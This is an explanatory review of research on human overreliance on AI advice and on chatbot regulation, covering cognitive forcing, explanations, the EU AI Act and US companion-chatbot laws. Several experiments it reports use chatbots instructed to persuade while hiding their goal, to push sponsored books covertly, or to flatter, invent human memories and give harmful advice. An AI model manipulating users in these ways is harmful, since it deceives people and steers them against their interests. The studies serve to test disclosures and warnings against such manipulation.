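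As with the alert threshold, which screen is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong answer can kill a patient and rejecting a right one wastes a few minutes, a hospital should strongly prefer screen B.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people could tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Researchers have not settled on one way to measure this ability. The interventions tested improved it in seven studies, reduced it in five and had no clear effect in six. Only two of the 22 studies recruited people with relevant expertise.

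Twenty of the studies had participants work in steps, typically giving their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. This lets researchers distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. But answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, so these experiments may understate overreliance on ordinary products, which show their answer immediately.

### When explanations help

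An explanation should help people notice bad reasoning, but reading it takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem alone.

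They tested the idea in five online studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The studies varied the maze, the explanation and the reward:

- A highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no detectable difference in small and medium ones, where people could find the way themselves more easily.
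- Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than the bare answer, because people had to trace them step by step.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
- People overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

Explanations had one advantage in the maze task: whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could see the error. When an AI misreads a scan, the mistake is rarely so easy to see in its explanation.

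Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested a different kind of explanation, called feature-based, which shows the factors that influenced the AI. These explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. This seems to contradict the maze result, but the two are consistent if overreliance depends on the effort of checking. A marked path through a large maze is easy to check even though the maze is hard to solve, whereas judging whether an AI weighed the right factors may take as much knowledge as making the decision.

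*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* found that feature-based explanations increased overreliance, while example-based explanations led to better decisions. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several forms of explanation in a board-like game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce overreliance errors and sometimes increased them, though participants finished sooner. Some participants may have treated an explanation as a sign that the answer was sound.

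The best result for explanations comes from an experiment with factory workers. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had Siemens workers inspect 200 images of electronic products for defects at their normal work pace. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. In a parallel experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without a heatmap. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the success rates on normal and abnormal images.

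| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Underreliance | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Factory workers with heatmaps accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers and rejected fewer of its right ones, and they took no longer, at about five seconds an image. They could look at the marked spot, compare it with the faultless product and see whether a part was missing. Radiologists with heatmaps also became more accurate overall because they rejected far fewer of the AI's right answers, but they accepted more of its wrong ones. A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist must still judge whether a shadow there is a lesion.

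A hospital that reported only the gain in accuracy would miss the rise in overreliance. It might accept more overreliance in return for higher accuracy in a screening tool whose results a second doctor checks, but not in one whose errors nobody else would catch.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They had about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

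Two versions of the interface showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Three others used forcing:

- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it.
- **Update:** people made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** people looked at a message saying that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds.

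| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: correct choice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: made a different error | n/a | 27% | 26% |
| All meals: correct choice | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct choices on meals where the AI was wrong. People without AI still did much better on those meals. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

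Across all the meals, forcing made no detectable difference to performance, much as on the invented screens. The averages suggest that it raised performance by about 19 points on meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five on the three-quarters of meals where the AI was right. When people rejected a wrong suggestion, they replaced it with a correct answer only about half the time.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) combined explanations with cognitive forcing by showing people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. They tested this with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect AI suggestions.

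### Harder judgements

The meal and maze tasks have correct answers that a careful person can find. Forcing people to think may help less when more thought does not reveal the error. For example, someone deciding whether a person in crisis is dangerous lacks facts that a moment's delay will not supply, and a wrong answer has no visible flaw like a maze path that crosses a wall.

Changing how the AI words its advice can help with such decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system described the case with a flag, without recommending an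 action, their decisions stayed unbiased. This supports having the ward screen show "about 4 in 10 patients with this alert get worse" rather than an instruction to page a doctor, although the experiment measured bias, not clinical accuracy.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier experiments used multiple-choice questions with plainly right or wrong answers. Writing is harder to assess because a person can accept one sentence of AI text, rewrite the next and overlook an invented fact in the third.

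*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested forcing in a task where participants read a conversation and a reference document, then wrote the next reply. Some were forced to write their own reply before seeing the AI's. They used less of the AI's text than people who saw it immediately, but forcing did not offset the harm that the AI's invented statements did to the quality of the replies. Measuring only how much AI text people used would therefore have made forcing look successful.

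### Forcing on AI-written plans

Many AI tools now show a plan before a long task so that users can catch misunderstandings early, but people can accept a bad plan as readily as a bad answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising almost a thousand words of product reviews. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones.

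Participants first judged how ready the plan and draft were. The forcing step followed, and then they judged again and wrote feedback. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions:

- **Assumptions:** choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed in order to include it.
- **What if:** pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question.
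- **None:** click "Proceed".

The assumptions question reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's reported mental workload. It may have worked best because the flaw in a plan is often a false assumption. Someone who asks what a step takes for granted may notice that the task never said it, while someone can imagine a step failing without asking whether it belongs in the plan. Asking both questions did not combine their benefits, and Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues conclude that combining forcing steps may be useless or even harmful.

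The experiment cannot show which kinds of error the question helps people catch, because each flawed task contained a different kind. Participants also had no choice about using the AI and reviewed fixed plans that were not their own. In practice, people who know what they want from a document might spot a bad plan without help, or they might be in more of a hurry and miss it.

### Friction in chatbot writing

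Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested the broader idea of design friction, which means deliberately making part of an interaction slower or harder. Twenty-four people each wrote eight short paragraphs: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and six with chatbots that had different frictions.

| Friction | How it worked | Ownership, rise on a 5-point scale |
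|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot only asked questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts needed 20 words or more; replies were about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Replies were one sentence long | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Replies disappeared after 15 seconds until the user slid a timer again | 1.21 |
| User Echo | The user drafted an answer before seeing the reply | 1.04 |
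| Hold Reveal | The user held down four keys to read the reply | 1.00 |

All six frictions raised people's workload and their sense of owning the text, compared with the ordinary chatbot, which scored 2.00 for ownership. Most also helped people recall what they had written. The average recall score with the ordinary chatbot was 0.38 out of 1. Elenchus raised it by 0.40, while User Echo did not improve it.

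However, people felt the most ownership (4.71) and remembered the most (0.88) when they wrote without AI. They also finished faster alone than with any of the frictions, and several frictions took more work than writing unaided. The ownership scores may therefore mainly reflect how little the chatbot contributed. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) also found that workload and ownership moved together, with AI suggestions lowering both by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale.

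The friction study did not plant errors in the chatbot's replies, so it does not show whether any of the designs stops people from accepting wrong answers. Participants' comments do help distinguish useful effort from wasted effort. Those who liked Elenchus said that its questions gave them directions to think in, while one participant said that Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal made them focus on coping with the sudden loss of information. Another, who already had an argument and wanted facts to support it, found Elenchus frustrating, so a useful friction can still get in the way of some tasks.

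### Protection and satisfaction

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Researchers often cite this trade-off, but the evidence for it is weaker than that statement suggests. On five-point scales, people rated forcing slightly lower than explanations for liking (3.62 against 3.78) and trust (3.72 against 3.91), but both differences could be due to chance. They did find forcing significantly more complex. More clearly, people who liked or trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. Forcing could explain this correlation, but so could a tendency for trusting people to follow bad advice.

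Users can also be more satisfied with a less effective safeguard. In the study of AI plans, people thought the what-if question was more helpful than the assumptions question, although the assumptions question protected them better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise describes a tension between satisfying users and preserving their oversight of AI. A company that chose between safeguards by user ratings might keep the less effective one. Similarly, some intensive care nurses preferred the monitors they performed worse with.

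The trade-off can be avoided. The factory heatmaps reduced both kinds of error without slowing anyone down, and the assumptions question added no measurable workload. Both let people examine a specific part of the AI's output with little effort, whereas a delay takes the same time whether or not the output contains an error.

A designer can also limit forcing to the cases where it matters most. If recording a judgement takes 20 seconds, nurses would spend more than five and a half hours recording one for each of the invented ward's 1,000 patients. They would spend 45 minutes if they did this only for the 135 patients with a red or amber alert. The hospital would still need another way to find the ten deteriorating patients whose rows stay plain, because nurses wouldn't be asked about them.

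### Adaptation over time

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but a nurse might face the same forcing step thousands of times. People in the friction study began working around the obstacles within minutes. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back into the prompt.

Some adaptations were useful. With one-sentence replies, people sent an average of six prompts instead of two, and some asked separately for a thesis, a claim and evidence. When replies would soon disappear, people also began asking for shorter ones. Short experiments cannot show which habits last. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some research has found that forcing worsens automation bias, and links this to "alert fatigue" among doctors.

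*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues against expecting people to learn when to trust AI, as they did with search engines, and so need fewer safeguards. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an AI agent carries out a series of actions that the user is expected to authorise. The paper adds that models are changing faster than people can adapt. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it also applies to safeguards, since a forcing step that works for current errors may miss those of later models.

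Feedback would probably matter more than time alone. Participants in the main part of the maze studies never learned whether they had answered correctly, and many real users don't find out either. Those who do may learn to stop checking after a long run of correct answers. To measure such changes, experimenters need to follow the same people through repeated use, which is the subject of *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026).

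### Who benefits

Forcing may help people who already enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. The rise from 3% to 6% among people low in it could be due to chance. But on the simpler task of naming the ingredient to remove, the gains were similar, at 21 points for the high group and 17 for the low group.

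Other studies are also mixed on whether people's traits matter. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in need for cognition benefited more from an explanation without a recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected this trait to affect how much explanations helped in the hardest mazes, but found no such effect. With AI plans, people's traits influenced whether they revised their judgement, while the design of the forcing step had more influence on overreliance.

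One response is to adapt the safeguard to each person. On a hospital ward, this would mean giving nurses a personality test and treating some of them as less willing to think, which creates a tension between protecting patients and respecting staff. Making the safeguard easier for everyone avoids this tension.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law makes overreliance partly a matter of interface design. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

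- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article also requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

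The Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A vendor therefore has to check whether the postponement has taken effect before relying on either set of dates.

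Article 14 requires that people remain aware of overreliance, which is weaker than requiring them to catch errors. It does not prescribe explanations or cognitive forcing, and it sets no limit on overreliance. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that formal oversight does not guarantee independent judgement. A psychiatrist could be legally responsible for a decision while in practice deferring to a risk score, though the paper acknowledges that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited.

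*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. An override button provides the power and a good explanation may provide some of the knowledge, but neither keeps a tired person motivated through hours of mostly correct output.

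In four workshops, Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers. Participants had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted clearer responsibilities, information about where the AI was weak, a meaningful role, and contact with other overseers. The workshops did not test whether an interface with these features would help people catch more errors. A hospital could test that on its own screen by adding wrong scores to simulated cases and counting how many the nurses accept.

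## Disclosures and warnings in chatbots, in law and in experiments

Article 14 relies on people assigned to oversee a high-risk system. Nobody oversees a teenager's conversation with a companion chatbot, so lawmakers have relied heavily on disclosure, especially a notice that the chatbot is an AI. In a large experiment, this notice made no meaningful difference to how much a chatbot changed people's minds. People were harder to sway when they learned what the chatbot was trying to do or were warned as it tried to steer them, but chatbot laws rarely require either.

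### What the laws require

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, point out that the article does not prescribe a specific interface. An opening message and a permanent banner could both comply.

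In the United States, the states have legislated first. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve state laws on companion chatbots at the start of September. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI, and a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Some require the notice only at the start, while others also require it during long conversations. Ten of the laws add protections for minors, typically against sexual content and emotional manipulation. Washington bars chatbots from telling any user that they are human. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

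California and New York have since passed stricter chatbot laws to protect children. California's governor signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires particular interface features, restricts what a chatbot may say to a child, and makes companies assess their products. New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for minors from 1 January 2027, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

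| Law | Interface features it requires | Features or behaviour it bans | Assessments it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | A notice that the user is dealing with an AI, in any form | None | None |
| Twelve state laws | An AI notice and referral to crisis services | Varies; most restrict sexual or manipulative content for minors | None common to all |
| California SB 1119 | For children: repeated AI notices, usage reminders, time limits, parental controls | For children: claims of emotion, romantic interest, excessive flattery and others | Risk assessment, interface tests, independent audits |
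| New York S9051B | None, but operators must check age before offering the banned features to adults | Twelve features for minors, including simulated emotion | None |

Both new laws cover more than apps sold as companions. California's applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that this probably includes some general-purpose assistants. New York's law applies to generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language.

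### Telling people that a chatbot is an AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI notice in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 applied. They recruited 1,500 UK adults online. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

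One randomly chosen group saw no disclosure, and another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points as practically equivalent. The data ruled out a larger effect in either direction, which is stronger evidence that the label made little difference than merely failing to detect an effect.

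Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but they learned almost nothing new from it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% of people knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% mistakenly remembered seeing a label. *CompanionSim* (2026), a paper on humanlike chatbots, likewise cites evaluations in which standard disclaimers often had little effect in real use.

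A notice could do more where people might be fooled, such as on a phone call with a natural voice. California's SB 1119 similarly requires operators to give users in general a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. People also have a claim not to be deceived about what they are talking to, whether or not the truth changes their behaviour. The experiment is therefore evidence against using the AI notice to protect people from persuasion, but not against requiring it for the sake of honesty.

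### Disclosing a chatbot's purpose

A third group in the same experiment saw the same label and banner, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the others. The chatbot was identical for all groups and had no information about which disclosure a person had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments accordingly.

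People who saw the instructions argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative. They rated the chatbot five points colder out of 100, but they were not detectably angrier. They also did not rush to leave, sending an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the group without a disclosure. However, everyone in the experiment had to complete two rounds, whereas people who received such a message from a real campaign could ignore it.

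The disclosure weakened the campaign's argument and also led people to judge its methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. Campaigns therefore have good reason not to volunteer this information, and competition alone is unlikely to make them disclose it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which does not govern chatbots but requires advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the recipient. They also want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, because a company could misstate its purpose.

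The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal may put people off more than learning that it wants to persuade them, and an honest vaccination service would have no such order to disclose. The researchers also chose policies where an earlier study had found strong persuasion, tested one model, and showed the disclosure once. People who saw a similar card every day might stop reading it.

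A smaller change of mind is not always better. The study measured how far people's views moved, but not whether the chatbot's arguments were sound. A disclosure that makes people resist good evidence as much as bad would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is persuading them, which is a reason to test disclosures separately with accurate and inaccurate chatbots.

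### Labelling paid recommendations

Advertising is the most familiar example of a hidden purpose, and the usual remedy is to label it. SB 1119 requires operators to clearly and conspicuously label any advertisement shown to a child. It also forbids them from using personal information from the conversation to target advertising at a child.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a label on 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Participants browsed a real catalogue and chose a book to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a shopping assistant run by one of five leading AI models.

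| Interface | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

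The second column of figures gives the average share of the books people identified as promoted that actually were, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. Putting sponsored books first had little effect, but when the chatbot was instructed to sell them, people chose sponsored books at nearly three times the rate on the search page. That rate was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so the label may have helped somewhat. More than half of the people shown it still chose a sponsored book.

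The low identification rate in the labelled group seems odd, because the labels disclosed the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have connected sponsorship with bias in the chatbot. For example, someone can see "Sponsored" under a thriller and still take the chatbot's recommendation as impartial.

These results appear to conflict with the political experiment, where disclosure halved persuasion. However, the warnings differed, since the shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote some products but did not read its instructions. The decisions also differed. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the rest, and a shopper who liked the sound of one lost little by choosing it. A label might have a greater effect when the product is overpriced or unsuitable, because knowing about the sponsorship would then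 give the buyer a reason to look elsewhere.

Participants did object to some extent once the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books. They could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and at first they kept it at similar rates whichever interface they had used. After the explanation, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The drop was as large among people who had seen the labels as among those who had not, so the labels apparently had not conveyed what the explanation did.

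Usability testing would have missed the problem, because people in the chatbot groups rated their experience and satisfaction higher than people who used the search page did. They were no more confident, however, that the book suited them.

### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

A label looks the same whether or not the chatbot is steering the user. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that appear only when a separate program flags a message as possibly manipulative. An animated dog beside the chat barks at the flagged message, names the suspected tactic and asks a question to make the user reconsider, without telling the user what to decide.

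The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. Ten of its 28 replies followed instructions to use a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own interests. In one, the chatbot called a hotel a "boutique gem" and gave a nearby alternative one plain sentence, although the alternative was cheaper and had higher ratings. Other replies flattered the user, invented human memories for the chatbot, raised topics the user hadn't asked about or gave harmful advice. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

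Each group had 30 people:

| Safeguard | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning, easy to dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly. Half of the people without a safeguard picked the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. Cognitive forcing had reduced overreliance in the experiment on meals, but it gave no clear benefit here. The group that had to write a reply did not differ reliably from either the group without a safeguard or the group with the dismissable warning. The experiment had too few people to establish that writing a reply made the warning less effective.

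In the experiment, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages. The safeguards did not detectably change this, although the dismissable warning changed how people behaved. A safeguard may therefore work even if users cannot say what it protected them from, and a survey of their awareness would have missed the benefit. Conversely, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who correctly noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

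The dog warned people too often. In the group with dismissable warnings, it gave about 13 alerts per person on average, roughly four of them for messages that the chatbot had not been instructed to make manipulative. The compliance figures cover only the manipulative messages, so they do not show whether the alerts also made people reject good suggestions. That would be the same problem as the wrongly rejected answers on the invented screen B. Frequent false alarms would also matter more after a month than after half an hour, because people stop noticing repeated warnings. According to research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people keep noticing warnings for longer if their appearance varies, and are less likely to disregard a message that arrives between tasks than one that interrupts them.

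A monitor that reads every message may protect users, but it also intrudes on their privacy. In a survey the researchers cite, 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. The prototype sent messages to a model on the researchers' server, but they want future versions to run on the user's device. A company that profits from steering users would be a poor choice to run the monitor, because a program that can quietly change people's decisions could be used to steer them as well as protect them. The researchers call for independent audits of the monitor because of this risk.

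### Reminders and breaks

California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025), required operators to remind users they knew to be minors every three hours to take a break. Eichen and Leong explain that SB 1119 repeals this rule. The new law requires usage reminders without fixing an interval, and a notice, repeated during long conversations, that the child is dealing with an AI. Unless a parent changes the settings, it also limits children to one-hour sessions and a total of two hours a day with an operator's companion chatbots.

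The statute sets no delayed start date for the repeal, but the new features become mandatory only on 1 July 2027. California therefore appears to require neither the three-hour reminder nor its replacements in the first half of 2027.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study the harms of companion chatbots, criticise reminders in an opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They think it is a mistake to assume that a required reminder will do much for someone who deliberately sought out a chatbot. This fits the political experiment, in which nearly everyone already knew. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated.

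The effect of a reminder probably depends on the conversation. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* contrasts a lonely person seeking support with someone having a less emotional exchange. The lonely person may take "I am not human" as confirmation that nobody is there. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message said they wanted to join the chatbot in its reality. A single case cannot show whether a reminder would have made matters better or worse.

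Users' accounts make the worry plausible. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) examined posts about Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and found emotional attachment in 4,432 of them, about a fifth. In one case, a chatbot's claims to be real made the user wish they were true, and knowing they were false distressed the user. The reminder would have been accurate, but the chatbot's claims had made the truth painful. This suggests stopping the claims rather than correcting them every hour.

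*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who disclosed more about themselves to companion chatbots tended to have lower well-being. It recommends that systems which encourage such disclosure state explicitly that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. The finding is only a correlation, so this recommendation, like the warning against reminders, is a precaution.

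Neither side tested a reminder. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want to abolish reminders, and call finding the best way to deliver them a critical research priority. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. A useful trial would assign reminders at random among regular users, follow their well-being and hours of use for months, and report the results for lonely people separately. It would also test break reminders on their own, because users may not know they have been chatting for an hour but usually know they are talking to an AI.

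### Banning simulated emotion

New York has gone furthest in prohibiting the behaviour itself. Under S9051B, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, alive or capable of human emotions, or imply that it has a personal relationship with the user. It also may not flatter the user, offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. California's SB 1119 restricts much of the same behaviour, including claims of emotion, expressions of romantic interest and disproportionate praise, but it requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent it, whereas New York prohibits operators from providing chatbot features that behave this way.

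A ban does not depend on a child reading a notice or acting on it. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, adults flagged claims of human experience more than any other tactic, but still only 14% of the time, and children might flag them even less often. The adults went along with 73.3% of the suggestions that accompanied these claims. The researchers did not test the same suggestions without the claims, so the experiment does not show how much the claims contributed.

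Defining what to ban is difficult. According to ABC News, Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. They leave unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. For example, if a pupil asks a chatbot which of two story endings it prefers, the chatbot would have to discuss them without saying "I prefer the second", because the statute covers opinions that the user has asked for. The statute also covers fictional characters presented as human, which could rule out interviewing a simulated Cleopatra for a history lesson.

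The Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version for similar reasons in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It argued that the definition covered homework tutors, language-learning apps, accessibility tools and shopping assistants that posed none of the dangers of a companion. The final statute exempts businesses' internal tools, as well as chatbots for customer service, research or technical assistance that cannot discuss anything else. It does not specifically exempt tutoring, and it still covers general assistants that help with homework.

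The two states also treat chatbot memory differently. New York forbids a chatbot from using anything a minor said about health, well-being or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This should make it harder for a companion chatbot to build intimacy by recalling what a minor has confided. Read literally, it would also stop the chatbot from using a mention of self-harm from the day before to recognise that the minor is in danger. SB 1119 also turns off long-term memory by default, but makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

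A sudden change in a chatbot's manner could hurt children who are already attached to it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had relied on one companion chatbot for more than a year. After an update made it colder and more distant, the user felt rejection and something like grief, despite knowing it was not human, and stopped using it. This is one person's account, and leaving may have been good for that person in the long run. But New York's statute does not provide for withdrawing features gradually, so operators would have to plan that themselves before January.

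### Previewing a chatbot's persona

Many people now write the personalities of their own chatbot companions. Character.AI users have made more than 2.7 million chatbots, according to *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025). A user's instruction to "be supportive" could produce a chatbot that never disagrees, and the user might learn this only after talking to it. A preview of the likely persona might let the user fix the instruction before the conversation starts.

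Karny and colleagues built a display of a chatbot's traits from the model's internal activity. For each trait, such as empathy, they gave a small language model opposite sets of instructions, recorded its activity under each set as it answered the same questions, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the trait. They could then measure how far a user's own instructions moved the model in that direction, and show the results as a circular chart with a longer wedge for a stronger trait.

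Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted its traits. They misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), than the model's activity indicated. The researchers compared the predictions with their own scores of that activity, not with what the chatbots later said, so the size of the errors depends on how well those scores predict behaviour.

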